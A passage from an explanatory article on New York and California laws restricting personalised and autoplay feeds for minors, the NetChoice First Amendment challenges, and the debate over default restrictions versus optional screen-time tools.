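The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on both proposals. The Digital Fairness Act would then apply 12 months after it enters into force.

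### Personalised feeds in New York and California

New York and California generally define a feed as addictive if the platform selects or ranks user-generated posts based on information about the user or the user's device. The definitions don't require proof that a particular feed leads to compulsive use.

| Law | What it restricts | Minors covered | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Personalised feeds, and notifications about them from midnight to 6 a.m. | Under 18, unless a parent consents | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
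| California's SB 976 (2024) | Personalised feeds, and notifications at night and in school hours | Under 18, unless a parent consents | An appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 |
| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Personalised feeds and autoplay | Under 16 | Signed on 10 September 2026 |

New York's rules require a platform to establish that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before it shows a personalised feed. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) explains that search results and posts from accounts a teenager follows can fall outside the definition. A teenager could therefore scroll without limit through posts from 2,000 accounts she follows, and she might see more dull posts than before because they aren't ranked by her tastes. In the 2020 experiment, adults with chronological feeds used Facebook and Instagram less. This suggests that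 New York's law won't make compulsive scrolling worse, as it might if unpredictable rewards were the main cause.

AB 1709 is stricter. It defines addictive features as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". In *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, Rijo (2026) reports that AB 1709 names personalised feeds and autoplay as such features, and that its definition of a feed makes no exception for parental consent. Children under 16 may keep an account only if the platform removes these features from it.

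California's attorney general can add other features by regulation. The state could use this power to restrict unpredictable rewards, for instance if an app withheld likes and released them at random moments. The attorney general would presumably need evidence that the feature foreseeably leads to compulsive use.

A company that knowingly violates AB 1709 can owe up to $50,000 for each child affected, or up to $25,000 if it was negligent. Negligence affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $2.5 billion, although a court must consider the company's size and its efforts to comply. A separate California law, which had not taken effect when Newsom signed AB 1709, requires platforms to check users' ages.

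### The free-speech challenges

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York in federal court on 23 November 2026. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the group believes the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice argues that arranging posts is a form of speech, that minors could miss information they would otherwise see, and that adults would have to prove their age to keep their feeds. New York replies that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms.

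The group had already challenged California's SB 976 in November 2024. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals mostly rejected the challenge in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), although Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) had called the law "obviously unconstitutional". The court blocked only a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a restriction based on the content of speech. Meta has since agreed in its settlement to hide like counts from American teenagers, which gives California much of what the blocked requirement would have achieved.

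The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether personalised feeds in general are speech. It thought the answer could depend on how each platform's algorithm works, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members at once. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts under its own standards as protected expression, but it did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform looks less like an editor if it claims only to show people what they want, but claiming editorial judgement gives it more responsibility for what children see.

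If a court treats personalised feeds as speech, the quality of the evidence will matter more. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. Most research on teenagers and social media has the same weakness. Experiments with feed ranking provide stronger evidence, but they involved adults and measured time spent on the platforms, so they do not show that personalisation causes compulsive use in minors.

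### Defaults and optional tools

Optional tools rely on people who find it hard to stop scrolling to limit their own use. The Commission criticized TikTok for this in February, finding its time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. TikTok's own figures support the criticism, showing that its 60-minute limit barely reduced teenagers' use. Olaizola Rosenblat makes a similar objection to Meta's optional chronological feed.

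A tool can work even if it is easy to dismiss. The Danish teenagers could dismiss the prompts they saw before opening an app, yet they used social media much less. A rule based only on how hard tools are to override could exclude prompts like these.

New York turns personalised feeds off by default for children, so parents have to act only if they want their child to have one. This is easier for parents who want the restriction, but a teenager may ask every day until a parent gives in. AB 1709 and the European one-hour limit prevent this argument by giving parents no power to lift the restriction. They also override parents who have thought about it and decided differently, including those whose 14-year-old uses recommended videos to learn the guitar.
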